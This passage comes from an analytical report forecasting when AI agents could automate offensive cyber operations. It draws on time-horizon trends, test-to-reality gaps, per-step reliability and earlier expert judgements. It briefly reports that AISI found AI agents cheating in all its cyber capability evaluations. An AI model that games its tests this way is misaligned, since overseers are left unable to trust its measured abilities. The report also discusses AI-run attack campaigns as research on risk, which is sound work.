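1. Coding, planning and keeping track of long tasks are general skills, and gains in them improve cyber performance without special preparation.
2. Developers will go on improving these skills at something like the recent pace.
3. Gains on cyber tests carry over to real targets.
4. Therefore automation will arrive sooner than the amount of cyber-specific engineering would suggest.

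As evidence for the first premise, AISI points out that cyber and software horizons have grown at similar rates. In February 2026 it estimated that the horizon for cyber tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and it calculates 4.2 months for METR's software tasks over the same period. Spill-over would produce similar rates, but so could separate training in each field, since programs can check answers automatically in both. Training small agents in one environment helped only a little in others, and nobody has published a direct test of whether programming practice alone produces hacking skill.

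Whether models gain cyber skills through transfer or direct training matters less for forecasting dates than it seems, because attackers will eventually have more capable models either way if developers keep training them on security tasks. Transfer matters for the parts of an operation that developers don't train models to do, such as avoiding detection. If general skill carries over to those parts, performance on them should improve along with the rest. Otherwise, they will limit what models can do in whole operations, even as scores on single stages keep rising.

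Good evidence of rapid past progress supports the second premise, though the rate depends on the period chosen. METR estimated that software horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019 but every 89 days since 2024. Part of the apparent speed comes from the choice of tasks, since METR's older task set gave a doubling time of 109 days for the same recent period. Progress is also uneven across tasks. AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite.

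Gains on tests are a less certain guide to gains against real targets. The October update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) concluded that performance in test environments was translating into real-world effects, both helpful and harmful, but it also described significant weaknesses in AI systems' ability to carry out full attack sequences without human guidance. AISI says its horizon estimates do not show how these abilities will carry over to defended systems. It also found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and an agent that passes a test by cheating has not shown that it can do the task.

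The argument also leaves out how general progress helps defenders. Sperisen and colleagues note that AI may be strengthening defence too, and that tests of attack alone miss this. If a better model helps both attackers and defenders find flaws, the outcome depends on who acts first. A company has to verify a repair and install it without disrupting its business, while an attacker needs only one flaw that is still exploitable. Each new model will probably hurt companies that repair their systems slowly, though it may help those that do so quickly.

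Both arguments turn on how much worse agents do in real operations than on tests, and on whether that difference is shrinking.

### How fast cyber time horizons have grown

In *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, Peters (2025) made an early estimate of cyber time horizons by applying METR's method to five cyber benchmarks, whose tasks would take a human expert from half a second to 25 hours. Peters found that the horizon doubled about every five months and that the best models had a 50% horizon of six minutes. Peters's later note, *Extending cyber task horizons*, lists as a limitation that each model had only one attempt at a task.

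Ten security professionals took part in testing for a newer study by Lyptus Research. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the time horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex had 50% time horizons of about three hours.

These two results don't form a single trend. Going from six minutes to three hours is a 30-fold increase, or nearly five doublings. Peters tested models available in June 2025, and Opus 4.6 appeared the following February, so the horizon would have had to double about every seven weeks, much faster than either study found. Most of the jump probably comes from differences in tasks and methods, which is a reason to trust the absolute horizons less than the growth rates.

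AISI's estimate of the horizon's doubling time fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026. A government announcement in December, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, also gave the eight-month figure. Over two years, the horizon would grow eightfold at the first rate and about 34-fold at the second. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then clearly exceeded both trends, and AISI said in May 2026 that it could not yet tell whether they marked a faster trend or an isolated jump.

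These estimates use an 80% chance of success and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, which gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of 16 minutes. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. Leaving out any single model before Mythos Preview moves the 4.7-month figure only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the trend does not depend on one result. The estimates are less certain for the longest tasks, because only six take a person eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

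Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the strongest models' 80% horizon from roughly two hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is rough because the longest task in the suite in May took a person only 12 hours. The sevenfold increase equals about 13 months of progress at a doubling time of 4.7 months. Newer models gain more from the extra tokens than older ones, so the measured growth rate also depends on the limit. For models released over the previous year, AISI found a trend about 60% steeper at the higher limit, which would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to 2.9 months.

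### How much a gap between tests and reality delays automation

Suppose an agent's horizon in real operations is k times shorter than on tests. The real horizon then has to double log₂(k) times to reach the length that the test horizon has today:

delay = log₂(k) × doubling time

If k is 8, the horizon needs three doublings, which take a year at four months each. The delays for larger and smaller gaps, in months, are:

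| Gap between tests and reality (k) | Doubling every 3 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| 10 | 10 | 13 | 23 |
| 100 | 20 | 27 | 47 |

METR's long-run doubling time for software is seven months, and its figure for the period since 2024 is three months. Recent estimates for both software and cyber tasks are close to four months.

Even if agents are 100 times worse in real operations than on tests, they will match today's test results in real operations in a little over two years if their ability doubles every four months. A forecaster who is sure that tests greatly overstate ability can therefore still expect automation within a few years. Halving the doubling time would shorten the delay as much as reducing the gap from 100-fold to 10-fold.

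No study has measured k for cyber operations. Gaps between other kinds of task can be large. In 2025, METR found that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. A larger budget can offset part of the gap. If real targets shorten the horizon tenfold, but an attacker buys the extra tokens that lengthened it sevenfold in AISI's tests, the remaining gap is a factor of about 1.4 and the delay is only two months. This assumes that extra computing helps as much against real targets as it does in exercises, which is unlikely where defenders are watching.

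Limits on access add a separate delay. Developers can restrict their strongest models or train them to refuse harmful requests, but anyone can run a model whose weights are public. AISI estimates that these open models trail the leading closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. A group that cannot get around a company's safeguards would therefore wait about four to seven months for an open model with the same ability.

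The formula is crude because it keeps the gap between test and real horizons constant. If test horizons double every four months and real ones every six, a tenfold gap becomes fortyfold after two years. If transfer improves, both the gap and the delay shrink. The formula also counts every difficulty in a defended network as extra task length. A longer horizon may not help if the network has no route that the agent could find, or if its staff stop every intruder within an hour.

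### How reliability affects whole operations

The chance of finishing a long operation also depends heavily on reliability at each step. If the steps are independent and the agent can't recover from a failure, an agent that finishes AISI's 32-step company network 30% of the time must succeed at each step with probability 0.30^(1/32), or 96.3%. For an agent that finishes 60% of the time, the figure is 98.4%.

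AISI measured finishing rates of 30% and 60% for two versions of Mythos Preview a month apart. Under this per-step model, an improvement of about two percentage points in the success rate at each step doubled the rate of complete success. An agent can therefore fail at whole operations for a long time and then suddenly start to succeed, without a comparable jump in its skill at single steps.

A small drop in success per step can also greatly reduce an agent's chance of finishing when it moves from a test to a real target. If unfamiliar equipment lowers its success per step from 98.4% to 96%, its chance of finishing 32 steps falls from 60% to 27%. The relative difference grows in longer operations. Over 100 steps, an agent with a 96.3% success rate per step would finish about 2% of the time, compared with about 20% for an agent with a 98.4% rate.

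This model is also crude, because agents recover from many mistakes and steps differ in difficulty. An agent with a 96.3% chance of completing each step and no ability to recover should complete 18 of the 32 steps on average before its first failure, but the earlier version of Mythos Preview completed 22. With only ten attempts, that difference could be chance, but it would also fit a network whose hardest steps come late. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol always failed and the Astra models succeeded in every completed run, as one would expect if success depended on a few obstacles that a model either can or cannot overcome.

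If most failures come from a few such obstacles, neither an average success rate per step nor a trend in horizons will predict failures well. Forecasters would need to learn which obstacles real defenders create, then test agents on them.

### How published forecasts treat the gap

AISI measures trends in its tests but does not use them to forecast dates for real operations, and it says its fitted curve is neither a prediction nor a law.

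Romeo Dean's *Security Forecast* (2025) quantifies the gap for AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress published in April 2025 by a group now called the AI Futures Project. The forecast defines the hacking horizon as the time T for which an AI can solve half of the hacking tasks that would take a top team of five people time T. The AI must do this at no greater cost than the team.

Dean started from Cybench, the benchmark of professional contest problems, which took the fastest human teams between two minutes and 25 hours to solve. Contest problems are better specified than most hacking goals, so Dean treated near-perfect success on them as equivalent to 50% success on real tasks. They also always have a solution, while a team attacking an ordinary target might have to try about five equally slow approaches before one works. Dean therefore divided the solving time by five, so an AI that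 could solve every 25-hour contest problem would have a hacking horizon of five hours. The factor of five is an assumption, but under the formula above it delays automation by only about nine months at a four-month doubling time.

The forecasts for the best unreleased model of the leading US company were:

| Date | Cybench score | Hacking horizon |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 40% | 10 minutes |
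| December 2025 | 80% | 50 minutes |
| December 2026 | 100% | 5 hours |
| April 2027 | – | 24 hours |
| August 2027 | – | 400 hours |
| December 2027 | – | 200,000 hours |

Up to December 2026, the horizon doubles about every five months, which agrees well with the later estimates by AISI and Lyptus Research. Over the following year it grows 40,000-fold, doubling every 24 days. Dean derives this growth from the scenario's assumption that AI will speed up AI research up to a thousandfold and that hacking ability will improve with it. If the horizon kept doubling every five months, it would be about 26 hours in December 2027. The assumption about research speed therefore affects the forecast for later dates far more than any reasonable discount for the difference between contests and real targets would.

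Other forecasters ask experts to judge the gap between test results and real attacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) used a Delphi study, in which experts typically give estimates, see the group's answers and revise their own. The experts, along with language models that simulated experts, used scores on Cybench and another benchmark, BountyBench, to estimate quantities in models of real attacks. A computer simulation then combined the estimates and their uncertainty. The results indicated that AI makes attacks faster and more effective and lets them reach more targets. Because the method shows how test scores are converted into estimates about real attacks, later evidence can correct the conversion. The method does not replace that evidence, and language models asked to play experts may only repeat what experts have already written.

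In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts about financial losses from cybercrime. Its report, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, uses the nearly $21 billion in losses reported to the FBI for 2025 as its baseline, about double the 2022 figure. The median expert expected losses of $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid.

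In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks by 2030, so a difference of 52% is surprisingly small. This may be because many panellists expected most of the growth to come from deception, such as faked voices and personalised messages, which doesn't require an agent that can take over a network. These forecasts are mainly about assistance and automated fraud, and they would hardly change if AI became able to carry out whole operations against defended networks three years later. They are also medians, and in the rapid scenario the experts gave a one-in-four chance of losses of $93 billion or more.

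*Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026) similarly predicts that from 2026 to 2028, existing methods will become faster and easier to use, and AI-based services will sell them to more criminals, while only some attackers will exploit the most advanced abilities early. Task-specific engineering costs very little per attack when software is built once and sold to thousands of customers, so a forecast based on such services can come true even if transfer stays poor.

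The *State of AI Report* predicts that, in the year to 2027, an AI-led cyberattack will steal the complete weights of a closed frontier model from a leading laboratory. This is close to a forecast of a whole operation against a well-defended target. Dean reports that 21 of the 27 respondents to a poll at a security workshop in November 2024 agreed that a state would most likely steal such weights from a US company before 2030. The poll's forecast does not depend on AI leading the attack, so a theft by human spies would also fulfil it.

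### How earlier judgements held up

In 2024 the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, published DFRLab's *Hacking with AI*, which assessed what language models could add to each phase of a cyberattack. It found the clearest benefits in deceiving people and gathering information. The models did not seem to outperform existing tools at finding software flaws, and there was no evidence yet that they could complete several phases without human intervention. Its evidence included a June 2023 experiment in which four people, three of whom had never programmed, played hacking games using ChatGPT or a search engine.

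The finding about autonomy holds up well as a description of the models of that time. The paper also warned that autonomy needed continued attention because people discover some of a model's abilities only after its release. But the finding would have been badly wrong as a forecast for the rest of the decade. Little more than two years after the experiment, the operators of the 2025 espionage campaign had Claude working through several phases with occasional approval.

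In January 2024, the NCSC judged in *Impact of AI on cyber threat* that more advanced uses of AI were unlikely before 2025 and that sophisticated uses would very probably be limited to groups with good training data, expertise and resources. The timing fits the public record, since Just Security dates the first publicly reported AI-orchestrated hacking campaign to 2025. The prediction about who would be capable of sophisticated uses has held up less well. By April 2026, according to Sperisen and colleagues, people without cyber expertise could use Claude Code to solve challenges that had defeated most technically trained participants the year before. Solving challenges is easier than attacking a company, but these users needed neither their own training data nor much money.

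Forescout, a security company, tested models in two successive years. *AI-driven cyberattacks remain rare as models show key flaws* (Harme, 2025) reports on more than 50 simulations from the earlier round. Of the models tested, 48% and 55% failed the two tasks that involved finding flaws, and 66% and 93% failed the two that involved turning a flaw into a working attack. No model completed every phase, and Forescout concluded that autonomous attacks were not imminent. Two months after the article appeared, Anthropic detected the espionage campaign. Forescout was still right that models could not run an attack alone, because the campaign relied on experienced operators and a prepared harness. But its conclusion was misleading as guidance on how soon AI would do most of the work in a real attack.

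Black Hat MEA's *From Ex Machina to everyday offensive tooling* reports that in the 2026 round, every model completed the basic flaw-finding tasks and half produced working attacks without help. It contrasts this with a 93% failure rate the year before, but that rate was for the harder task. About a third of the 2025 models had passed the easier one, so the size of the improvement depends on which task is used for comparison. The models also now worked as agents with tools and access to the code, so some of the gain came from the harness. They remained unreliable. On one piece of real software, every model reported at least one flaw that did not exist, and only two models completed the most complex task. Even so, ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that Forescout's Rik Ferguson was by then calling AI tools "a standard part of the attacker toolkit".

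The designers of Zero Energy underestimated progress as well, though the network turned out easier than they had intended.

Most of these judgements were accurate about the models tested but became outdated within one or two years, as would be expected if time horizons double every four months. At that rate, an 80% horizon of 15 minutes would grow to two hours in one year and 16 hours in two, so a statement that agents cannot do a day's work may need revising before readers have acted on it.

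The NCSC's 2025 judgement about fully automated advanced attacks has lasted longer, partly because disproving it takes more. The attack on Hugging Face is the strongest evidence against it, but that attack was an accident during a test. The judgement's wording doesn't settle whether such an accident counts as the development of an automated attack, so it is unclear whether the judgement has failed.
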